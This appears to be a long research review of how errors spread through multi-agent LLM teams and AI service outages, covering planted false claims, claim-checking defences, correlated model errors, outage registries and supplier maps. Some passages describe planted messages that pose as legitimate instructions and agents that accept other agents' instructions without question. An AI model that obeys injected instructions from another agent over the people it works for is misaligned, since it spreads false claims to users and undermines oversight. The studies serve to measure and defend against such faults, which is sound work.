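| Layout | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
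|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The other two layouts were so far above the threshold that they hardly test it. The fitted δ is close to zero, perhaps because a codeword makes no claim that an agent could disbelieve. But fits to undefended runs with false claims also gave low values, from 0 to 0.10. The agents seldom dropped a claim once they had adopted it, so the example with δ = 0.3 describes a team much better at correcting itself than the ones in the experiment.

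### Adding up the paths

The spectral radius applies to messages that keep circulating, but a chain of agents runs once and stops. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* with a method called REPA, which adds up every route an error can take in a run of limited length.

It begins by running the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. An AI model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From many such pairs, one regression estimates how far a change in an agent's output alters the next agent's input, and another estimates how much of that alteration appears in the next agent's output. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the link. If the matrix *W* holds the strengths of all the links, the total effect of an error on each agent comes from

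*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

The identity matrix *I* stands for the error at the agent where it enters, *W*² stands for all two-link routes, and the terms continue up to *W*ᴸ, where *L* is the number of links in the longest route. If agents take turns in a loop, each turn counts as a separate point in the network, so the loop becomes a longer, finite path.

In a chain of five agents where each link passes on 92% of a change, the only route from the first agent to the last has four links. The effect on the last agent, given by *W*⁴, is therefore 0.92⁴, or about 72%. *W*⁵ is zero because there is no sixth agent. Here, ρ = 0 means only that the error eventually stops spreading, possibly after spoiling the final answer. Where routes meet, their effects add up. If an error can reach the last agent through either of two others, and every link passes on half, each route contributes a quarter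 and the total is a half.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three open models from the Qwen family and six team layouts, mostly with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly an error should affect the final output, and this ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted one and ignores the route, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale against 0.25 to 0.26. The scoring model also received details of the planted error, which may have influenced the measurements even though it was instructed to ignore them. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a much smaller benefit from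 following risk over several steps. In sequential teams, doing so improved the detection of faulty agents by 0.03, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model of this kind can also help identify where to intervene. Yu and colleagues retrieved passages relevant to each question and gave them to the one agent that REPA selected. These teams were on average 19 percentage points more accurate than teams without the passages, and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Giving the passages only to the selected agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to every agent. It worked about as well with two of the three models, but noticeably worse with the third.

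In the same experiments, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points on average when the error was at one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in material that all the agents shared. For this sort of failure, what the agents share matters more than how they pass messages. Agents can sometimes correct another agent's mistake, but they have little to correct it with if they have all read the same wrong source.

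### Checking each claim on the way

Xie and colleagues propose a defence program that reads every message before delivery. It splits the message into claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. The mode that uses the least computation lets new claims through but labels them as uncertain. The strictest mode looks up every new claim in a knowledge base the researchers prepared, and the balanced mode does so only for influential agents, such as the hub.

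The researchers compared these modes with three simpler defences, averaging over three frameworks and several kinds of planted message:

| Defence | Runs free of the false claim at the end | Runs that were also usable | Tokens per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Guard that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard that restricts who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
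| Claim checking, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The two guards usually stopped the work along with the error. Claim checking avoided this by removing only the offending statement, but it used more tokens and time. When the program checked claims but did not block any, only 3% of runs ended free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence. In LangGraph, the mode that used the fewest resources did worse than the averages suggest when the planted claim looked like a legitimate instruction, keeping only 58% of runs clean.

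The threshold also does not show how fast an error will spread, which can matter more in a short task than whether the error would eventually take over. In the defended teams, the fitted β fell to between 0.04 and 0.07, but δ was zero, so the condition for growth still held. Yet only 4% to 18% of agents had adopted the claim by the end, because growth was slow and the runs ended before it could spread far.

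### Lost and damaged messages

An agent can also go wrong because a message arrives late, incomplete or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Messages Go Wrong* with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. They used three language models and three team layouts. A fault took effect in 15,882 runs, 80.2% of which failed. This figure probably overstates the harm, because some tasks failed even without a fault and some runs counted as failures when the answer was right but the required evidence was missing.

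Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that no agent rejected the message or stopped work. No failures were silent when the final evidence never arrived, but 76.2% were silent when part of the evidence was missing from a message that otherwise looked normal. Agents, like companies, notice lost service more easily than wrong content.

The agents' layout strongly affected how many tasks they completed despite the faults. A simple chain completed 3.3%, a team under a supervisor completed 3.2%, and a team with a second path that carried the evidence straight to the agent making the decision completed 53.0%. The third team's advantage came almost entirely from faults that struck after the evidence existed, since earlier faults deprived both paths of it. The researchers also copied the evidence onto the second path before they damaged the first, which guaranteed a sound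 backup that companies cannot count on. On a matched set of runs, switching to the layout with a second path rescued 19% to 27% of failures, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for switching to another language model.

Having time to try again also helped agents recover. In one group of administrative tasks, the researchers followed 110 runs that had lost the result of a web lookup. The agent later obtained another result in 82 of them, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

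Zhou and colleagues then tried two repairs on runs that had failed. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 68% of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32%, with no overlap. When the same fault reached every path to the evidence, neither repair helped and all 18 runs failed. Resending a corrupted message produces another corrupted copy, so recovery has to use a source that the fault has not affected.

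### When extra agents help and when they hurt

Extra agents can correct errors or multiply them, depending partly on how they divide the work. Suppose five agents each do a different part of a job and each makes a mistake 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one part is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A coordinator that catches three out of four mistakes reduces this to about 6%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this effect in general form. Voting can also reduce errors. If three agents answer the same question, each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

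*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a Google Research comparison of 180 agent set-ups, in which teamwork improved results by up to 80.9% on tasks that agents could do in parallel and worsened them by 39% to 70% on step-by-step reasoning. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes a better-known pair of numbers: teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. If 17.2 is the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's, the single agent must have failed less than 6% of the time, because the team's rate cannot exceed 100%. The number may instead refer to wasted work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one ratio for failed tasks and a separate one for the extra computation that poor coordination causes.

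Counting corrections and new mistakes separately shows more clearly how agents affect each other's answers. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, had two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answer multiple-choice questions independently. Each then read the other's reasoning and could revise its answer. A third model, Llama 3.2, made the final choice.

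| Subject | Questions | Phi-3 after revising | Gemma-2 after revising | Final choice compared with Gemma-2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 58 | 20 corrected, 1 spoiled | 5 corrected, 2 spoiled | 6 corrected, 2 spoiled |
| Machine learning | 110 | 6 corrected, 2 spoiled | 4 corrected, 2 spoiled | 5 corrected, 2 spoiled |
| Networking | 98 | 11 corrected, 3 spoiled | 5 corrected, 6 spoiled | 7 corrected, 9 spoiled |

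Phi-3 benefited most, rising from 60% to 93% in cybersecurity, where it had been much weaker than Gemma-2. Gemma-2 gained little. Across all 266 questions, the full procedure corrected 18 of its answers but turned 13 correct ones wrong. Sakib and Das also suggest monitoring how much the agents' reasoning differs as they work, to warn of possible errors. They report no test of how well this detects errors, so the monitoring in the title remains largely a proposal.

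Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, tested how a single message changes an agent's answer. Three copies of a small model answered each question separately, and each then reconsidered its answer after reading a message from one of the others. On medical exam questions, messages with full reasoning were more persuasive than messages with only an answer, whether or not they were correct. Wrong agents that read a correct agent's reasoning ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 39% when they saw only its answer. Correct agents that read a wrong agent's reasoning stayed right 42% of the time, compared with 80% when they saw only its answer.

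An instruction to check each claim in order changed the full-reasoning figures to 57% and 67%. All three arrangements averaged about 60%, not far above the 50% an agent would score by always copying or always ignoring the other. When both agents started wrong, a message led to the right answer in fewer than 3% of cases on each of the four test sets.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reviews several larger studies. One examined more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks and found failure rates of 41% to 87%, with fewer failures in systems that had an explicit verifier. Another injected 15 kinds of fault and found that one-way pipelines were very fragile, while designs that went over their work repeatedly scored 79% to 91% for robustness. This result can fit the growth condition, in which loops help an error spread, because a loop also gives a reviewer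 more chances to catch the error and so can raise δ as well as ρ.

A stronger model can be a worse safeguard. When the researchers in the same fault study told agents to accept another agent's instructions without question, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more closely.

### Planted errors and natural ones

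A planted error is easy to follow because its starting point is known, but it may not behave like a mistake that an agent makes on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to where they first went wrong. The typical error passed through five recorded steps before anything visibly failed. In one set of these records, facts that an agent had made up surfaced after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations after 8.5. In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure. Perrow expected accidents to combine faults in this way, which an experiment with one planted error cannot reproduce. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents notice and correct their mistakes.

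The experiments also used small teams, typically of three to five agents, on set tasks with known answers. Many used small open models. A company's agents may work for days with live data and a shared memory, so the values of β and δ from a five-round test may not apply to them. The comparisons between layouts are probably more reliable than the percentages, because the task and model stayed the same while the layout changed.

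### A second model as a check

Copies of one model may share its blind spots, so a cautious company might have another company's model do the checking. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

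Models from the same company had more mistakes in common. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying both for safety would have given a customer almost no protection against these errors.

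Comparing shared errors with random choice can overstate how similar two models are, because some wrong answers are easy for any model to pick. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models shares a wrong answer with how often the remaining models do so on the same question. This separates the effect of the question from a similarity between the two models. Both matter equally to a customer, since either can lead the second model to repeat the first one's error.

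Shared mistakes can cancel the benefit of a vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

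*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of real events by three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging *n* forecasts that have equally large errors with correlation *r* leaves a fraction (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the error variance of a single forecast. For three forecasts, that is 33% if the errors are independent but 85% if *r* = 0.77, so the second and third models add very little.

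A second model can still help detect errors. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and the two give the same answer in 60% of those cases, they share 30% of the first model's errors. The other 70% appear as disagreements that a person could investigate. The same calculation applies to two providers whose downtime has a common cause. The second model helps only if someone resolves the disagreements by checking the facts, because a model acting as judge is prone to the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer too.

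Economists and computer scientists study the wider effects of algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations base their decisions on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Each employer, for example, may do better with an accurate shared scoring rule than with its own less reliable judgement. But when all employers use the rule, they overlook the same good candidates, and the outcome for society can be worse than if each had made its own mistakes. No single employer has a reason to change, because the harm comes from many employers using the same rule.

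Kim and colleagues tested this with real CVs in a simulated job market of up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. If all the firms used one model's ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections may be justified, since competent recruiters would also agree that certain applicants were unsuitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites Peng and Garg, who found that monoculture can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for those most at risk.

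According to research summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. An organisation could therefore choose an equally accurate second model that repeats as few of the first one's mistakes as possible. That may become harder if the most accurate models continue to resemble one another.

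## Records of AI service outages and of who depends on whom

Researchers planted most of the errors in the experiments above. Evidence about unplanned failures comes from records of real outages, which include operators' notices, engineers' repair reports and customers' complaints. These records give some idea of how often AI services fail and what stops working when they do. Maps of which companies supply which others can suggest where a failure might spread.

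### A registry of 5,868 incidents

Most model providers keep a status page, a public web page where they log disruptions. An early collection, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), covers three providers up to August 2024. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a much larger registry, covering 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu began with 8,189 reports from status pages, postmortems (operators' accounts of what failed and why), archived web pages, outage-tracking sites, news stories and developer forums. Providers often file several notices about one failure. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, opened 35 tickets, one every hour, during a single outage on 10 July 2026. Wu merged the duplicates, which left 5,868 incidents.

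Of these incidents, 3,085 happened at the 17 companies that train and serve their own models. Another 2,710 happened at general infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare, GitHub and Amazon Web Services, which Wu included for comparison, and the remaining 73 at cloud-hosted AI services and a coding tool. Wu confirmed 95% of the incidents at model companies against an official status page or an archived copy, but only 54 of the other 2,783 (about 2%), so the figures for model companies are more reliable.

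Even in the registry, the number of incidents depends on how much a company discloses. The registry lists 727 incidents at Anthropic and 650 at OpenAI, but only 7 at Baidu and 4 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Baidu's count is probably low because it publishes fewer notices, not because it is a hundred times more reliable than Anthropic.

Most of Wu's analysis covers only disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day. The 17 model companies had 709 of these, totalling about 2,587 hours. At least one of the companies was having such a disruption for 2,215 of the 15,600 hours to 12 October 2026, or about one hour in seven. Some requests presumably still got through during many of these disruptions.

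Wu found that 95% of providers' status reports give no root cause. Among the developer disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from failures at an upstream cloud company, 20% from faulty deployments or configuration changes, 19% from overload, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing.

The first figure shows that cascades from the cloud were the most common stated cause of AI outages, but Wu does not say how many incidents the percentages are based on. If 95% of the 709 disruptions were also unexplained, only about 35 had a stated cause, and the cloud caused nine or ten of those. These few may also be unrepresentative, because a provider has more reason to name the cause when a supplier was at fault, and a large cloud outage is easier to identify than an obscure bug. If the unexplained 95% could have had any cause, the cloud's true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 96%.

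### What stops when the AI stops

An outage can serve as a natural experiment because it takes AI away from many people at a time they did not choose. Wu used outages to study automated trading on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger records both the trades and the programs that make them. These programs look for opportunities, such as a price gap between two exchanges, and act on them without human approval. Wu identified 8,997 accounts that ran or installed such programs. Over 22 months, these accounts released about 2,700 new programs, roughly four a day.

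Wu modelled the number of operators releasing a trading program on day *t* as

*E*[*Yₜ*] = exp(α + β₀*Hₜ* + β₁*Hₜ₋₁* + β₂*Hₜ₋₂* + β₃*Hₜ₋₃* + weekday + month)

Here *Hₜ* is the number of hours on day *t* during which OpenAI or Anthropic had a disruption. The other *H* terms are the hours on the three days before, and the last two terms allow for quiet weekends and busy months. An eight-hour outage multiplies the expected number of releases that day by exp(8β₀), which Wu estimated at 0.67. Each hour of outage therefore cuts releases by about 5%. The main results are as follows:

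| What Wu measured | Level compared with normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Operators releasing a trading program, day of an eight-hour outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Operators installing any lasting program, day of the outage | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| Price-gap trades by running programs, during outages at any model company | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.02 |

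Wu attributes the two dips to programs being at different stages of development when an outage occurs. The outage delays programs in final testing that same day, and the delay to programs still being written shows up in releases two days later. Over the four days, operators made about 15% fewer releases than normal. The rebound on the third day is uncertain, so operators may have abandoned some programs rather than just delayed them.

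Operators had little reason to stop using their existing trading programs. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and competing programs select what to submit within milliseconds. A request to a language model in a data centre takes several seconds, which is too slow for this kind of trading.

The evidence that outages delay new programs is good but not conclusive. The ledger does not show which operators use AI tools, so Wu infers this from the timing. In an hour-by-hour analysis, releases fell to 0.68 of normal during OpenAI's outages but showed no clear change (0.96) when Wu pooled the outages of all 17 companies. Traders may not use most of the 17, but with only about four releases a day, a few coincidences could also affect the result. The drop persisted under five different ways of identifying the operators and after adjusting for cloud outages on the same day, which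 supports Wu's reading.

The finding that trading was unchanged also needs some qualification. On Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, price-gap trades were at their normal level during AI outages in general but about 5% below it during OpenAI's. Liquidations, in which a program repays part of a risky loan and takes the borrower's collateral at a discount, fell to between a fifth and a half of normal. Liquidations depend on sudden price movements, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outage began. Wu could not determine why they fell.

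The study distinguishes between needing AI to build software and needing it to run software. The traders seem to need it to build their programs but not to run them. A company that needs AI only for building is loosely coupled to its provider, because work on an unfinished program can wait a day. The retailer in the refund example needs AI for both. If the model provider goes down, the retailer's chatbot stops at once, but its engineers can usually manage without their coding assistant until the next morning. They may not be able to wait if they need the assistant to repair the chatbot and both run on the same model.

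Designers can sometimes use AI to build parts of a system that then run without it. The retailer could have a model help write fixed rules for simple refunds, run those rules on its own computers, and send only the difficult requests to a model. An outage would then stop only the difficult refunds. The rules would be less flexible than the model, and any mistake in them would stay until someone corrected it.

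People can also carry on without AI, at least for a few hours. Wu cites a 2025 report by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned some of what it had been suggesting. The traders' programmers did slow down, but not necessarily because they couldn't work without AI. A programmer who expects the tool back by the afternoon may choose to wait, whereas a support worker has a customer on the line. Little can be learned from short outages about the skills people may lose after years of relying on a machine.

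Wu cites five other studies that use AI outages, all about financial markets. Their subjects include investors' trading, inequality between traders, and how easily people can buy and sell cryptocurrency. Markets suit this method because they record the exact time of every trade. Few hospitals or retailers publish comparable data, and the method has produced little evidence about them so far.

Outages are not perfectly random either, because a service is more likely to fail from overload when its customers are busy. A simple comparison with quieter hours could then hide a drop in their work. Wu reduces this problem by controlling for the time of day or the day of the week, but a sudden rush of trading could still coincide with an overloaded model.

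### What Microsoft's internal records show

Providers know much more about their failures than they publish on their status pages. Two studies draw on Microsoft's internal records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models for customers. It records whether each incident affected one endpoint (the network address where customers' programs reach a particular model) or several.

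Of the 156 incidents, 150 (about 96%) affected a single endpoint. This suggests that when a model crashes or slows down, the failure is often contained. About 60% of the incidents began in the software that runs the model, mostly because requests took too long or the machines ran out of memory or processing capacity. These are the conditions that start an overload cascade, but very few incidents spread.

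The sample may make containment look better than it is. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and the study covers only levels 2 and 2.5. A failure that spread to many endpoints would probably be rated 0 or 1, so the worst cases may be missing. The 96% also measures only how far failures spread within Microsoft's platform. One endpoint can serve many customers, and all of their products may stop working when it fails.

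Failures also spread between the programs behind a single endpoint. In one case, the program that handled customers' connections reported long requests as failed when they exceeded its time limit, but the model later completed them successfully. The machines were working on answers that nobody was waiting for, as in the simulated queue of Alvaro and colleagues. In the same case, the speech software sometimes produced garbled output under heavy load, and service was lost because the next program failed when it tried to read that output.

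Microsoft fixed the first problem partly by sending long answers in pieces, which keeps the connection open. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The company also gave important customers their own endpoints so that other people's traffic could not overload them.

Recovery was often slow. A quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025, and a quarter took more than about 49 hours in May. Google's guide allowed about 17 minutes per outage for a service that aims to be up 99.99% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of Microsoft's incidents were probably partial, and in almost half of them the engineers only watched until the problem went away.

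Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found more widespread trouble in older Microsoft records, from June 2020 to February 2024. In 27.2% of the severe incidents, several functions of a service failed together or the whole service slowed down. In 6.3%, the cause was a bug that engineers could fix only by changing more than one service. These figures are a reason not to treat 96% as typical of all AI outages. They are still compatible with it, because a service can have many functions behind one endpoint and the two studies chose their incidents differently.

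Chen and colleagues also compared AI services with Microsoft's other cloud services:

| | AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported before any monitor did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Part of the difference arises because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another part probably comes from failures that produce no error message. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the service answered without an error, but the answer was bad or a safety filter had misjudged it. Some of the causes were physical. A worn-out graphics chip, for example, can make a model produce gibberish. A monitor that checks only whether the service responds will miss bad answers, so the first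 warning may come from a customer. Incidents reported by people are also more likely to go to the wrong team. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported.

Monitoring may have improved since then. Ranganathan and colleagues found that monitors caught 74% of the incidents in 2025, compared with 62% in the earlier study, although the two samples differ in other ways.

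Stated causes are hard to compare across studies because the same fault can have different names. Chen and colleagues attribute 27.2% of severe AI incidents at Microsoft to infrastructure, almost exactly the share that Wu attributes to upstream clouds. But Microsoft runs its own cloud, so it would record a broken server there as an infrastructure problem, while a model company that rents the server would record an upstream cloud failure.

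### Counting complaints

Complaints from users are easier to collect than internal records. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analysed 3.72 million reports on Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. It counted a day as a major disruption for a service if reports exceeded ten times the usual number. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

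The rise probably overstates how much less reliable the services became. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* explains that Ookla compared each service with its own median day, and that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. A service that usually gets 10 reports a day needs only 101 for a major disruption, while one that usually gets 1,000 needs more than 10,000. If a service has gained many users since the period that set its median, a minor fault that once produced a few dozen reports may now produce hundreds and push it over the threshold.

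Users often cannot tell which service has failed. During the outages of 3 September 2026, reports of problems with Gemini rose sharply although Google never announced any, according to 9to5Google's *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*. Some people may have blamed the wrong service, or Gemini may have had a fault that Google did not acknowledge.

In Wu's registry, Anthropic and OpenAI have similar total disruption time. Over 22 months, Anthropic had 303 developer disruptions totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175 totalling 887 hours. Ookla's count for one quarter, by contrast, was 39 days for Claude and 2 for ChatGPT. The periods and products differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

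Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, its Claude interface for developers was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, or down for roughly 20 hours. Wu's registry averages far more, about 113 hours per 90 days. Two differences in counting may explain much of the gap: Wu counts the full length of an incident even if only some requests failed, and includes Anthropic's coding tool and developer website. To know how long its own product would have been down, a customer needs a log of its own failed requests.

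Complaints still roughly indicate how many people an outage affected. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues that AI is becoming a deeper single point of failure than the cloud, because a company that uses it takes on the risks of both the cloud and the model provider. His argument is consistent with the fact that a service that relies on two providers can fail when either one does. But Ookla's complaint counts can't be used to test it, because people who report a chatbot outage rarely know whether the model or the cloud beneath it has failed.

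### A map of suppliers

Working out which companies a failure could reach requires knowing who supplies whom. Cen and colleagues began their map of the AI industry with 36 model providers. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for pages about each provider's partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model read more than 13,000 documents twice each and recorded every relationship it found. The researchers then checked 50 entries at random. They confirmed 45 in full and found one that described an existing deal as only proposed. They could not check the other four, for example because the page had disappeared. The check suggests that most of the recorded links are real, but it did not measure how many links are missing.

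To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues borrow an index from competition law. If *sᵢ* is company *i*'s share of all the links, the index is

*H* = Σᵢ *sᵢ*²

The inverse of the index, 1/*H*, is the number of companies with equal shares of the links that would give the same index. If two companies each have half the links, *H* is 0.5 and they count as two. If one has 80% and the other 20%, *H* is 0.68 and they count as about 1.5.

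| Part of the map | Companies | Links held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The links are most concentrated in chips and computing, where 740 companies are as concentrated as 18 companies with equal shares would be. Some concentration was inevitable, because a search that starts with 36 companies will find those companies more often than any others. The index counts documented links rather than sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that market shares based on revenue would look even more concentrated.

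The paper concludes that concentration is rising, but its measures conflict. The share held by the top tenth of companies and a general index of inequality have both risen since the end of 2023. But the number of equal companies that would produce the same level of concentration has also risen, which normally means that concentration is falling. Perhaps more large companies now share the top of the industry, while a growing number of small ones have only a few links each.

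A chokepoint is an organisation whose failure would affect many others. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used a program to sort the map into clusters of closely linked organisations, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. Google had the most with 574, followed by OpenAI with 496, Microsoft with 459 and Nvidia with 443. Among chip and computing companies, Nvidia had 165 such partners and the next company, AMD, had 48.

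A count like this can miss an important supplier that has few direct customers. TSMC, which manufactures chips for both Nvidia and AMD, had only 27 partners outside its cluster, but it came first on another measure, which ranks organisations by how far upstream they are. If its factories stopped, many companies that have never dealt with it would eventually run short of chips.

The map shows suppliers needed to build something and suppliers needed to run it in the same way, as upstream, so it does not show how soon a supplier's failure would affect others. If TSMC stops production, chips already in a data centre keep working, and the AI industry might not feel the loss for months. If the data centre itself fails, the services that run there can stop within seconds. Many other links on the map are investments or partnerships, and an investor's computer failure will not normally interrupt the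 companies it has invested in.

A customer with more links on the map is not always more exposed to outages. OpenAI makes its models available through both Microsoft's cloud and Google's. A customer who can switch between the two clouds is less exposed than one who needs both at once, but the two customers look the same on the map.

Some companies depend on each other. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its products, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, such mutual dependence can turn a gradual breakdown into a sudden collapse. In an outage, it would matter whether either company could restore its services while the other was down, but the documents do not show this.

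Public documents leave out much more. Cen and colleagues could not see private contracts or most paywalled pages, and they searched only in English and from San Francisco. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, appear in only one document each. When several documents cover the same link, they may disagree. In February 2026, for example, some news reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion. Companies also have little reason to say in a press release what the customer will do if the supplier fails.

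### Two outages on the same day

Combining the registry with the map could help show how failures spread, but it would not be enough. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic report trouble within ten minutes of each other, and the map shows that they rent computers from the same cloud company. The start times and the map fit two explanations. The cloud may have failed and taken both down, which would be a common-cause failure. Or OpenAI may have failed first, and its customers may have switched to Claude and overloaded it, which would be a cascade.

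Simultaneous disruptions at two providers may also be a coincidence. According to the registry, OpenAI had a disruption affecting developers about 5.5% of the time and Anthropic about 5.2%. If these were independent, they would overlap about 0.3% of the time, or about 46 hours over the 22 months. Much more overlap than that would suggest a shared cause or a cascade, though busy periods could produce some of it by overloading each company separately. Working out what happened on a particular day requires knowing the order in which the components failed, which providers sometimes publish in a postmortem.

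## Service failures followed step by step

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's interface for developers (its API) all failed. ChatGPT and Sora took nearly four hours to recover fully, and the API took more than four. OpenAI later published a step-by-step account of the failure. The trigger was a tool that engineers had just installed to make these services more reliable.

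### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers managed by a program called Kubernetes. In each cluster, the data plane does the work that customers see, such as running a model, while the control plane keeps track of the servers and assigns their work. The data plane is supposed to keep working if the control plane fails, but OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that a dependency on DNS prevented this. Programs in a cluster use DNS to look up each other's network addresses by name, and OpenAI's DNS needed the control plane to work.

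The new tool collected measurements from the control planes. Its settings made every server send the control plane demanding requests, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request grows in proportion to the number of servers, the total grows with the square of that number, so a cluster 100 times as large as OpenAI's test cluster would put 10,000 times the load on its control plane. The test cluster had shown no problem. Engineers had checked how much memory and processing time the tool would use in each cluster, but not the load it would put on the control plane.

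Caching then hid the damage for a while after the control planes began to fail, because programs could still find each other using the addresses each server had stored from earlier lookups. These copies expired over about 20 minutes, and by then the tool had reached nearly every cluster. The delay let the rollout continue because nothing seemed to be wrong, whereas a delay in a link normally loosens the coupling and gives people time to step in. As the copies expired, programs had to request fresh addresses, which added to the load on the control planes.

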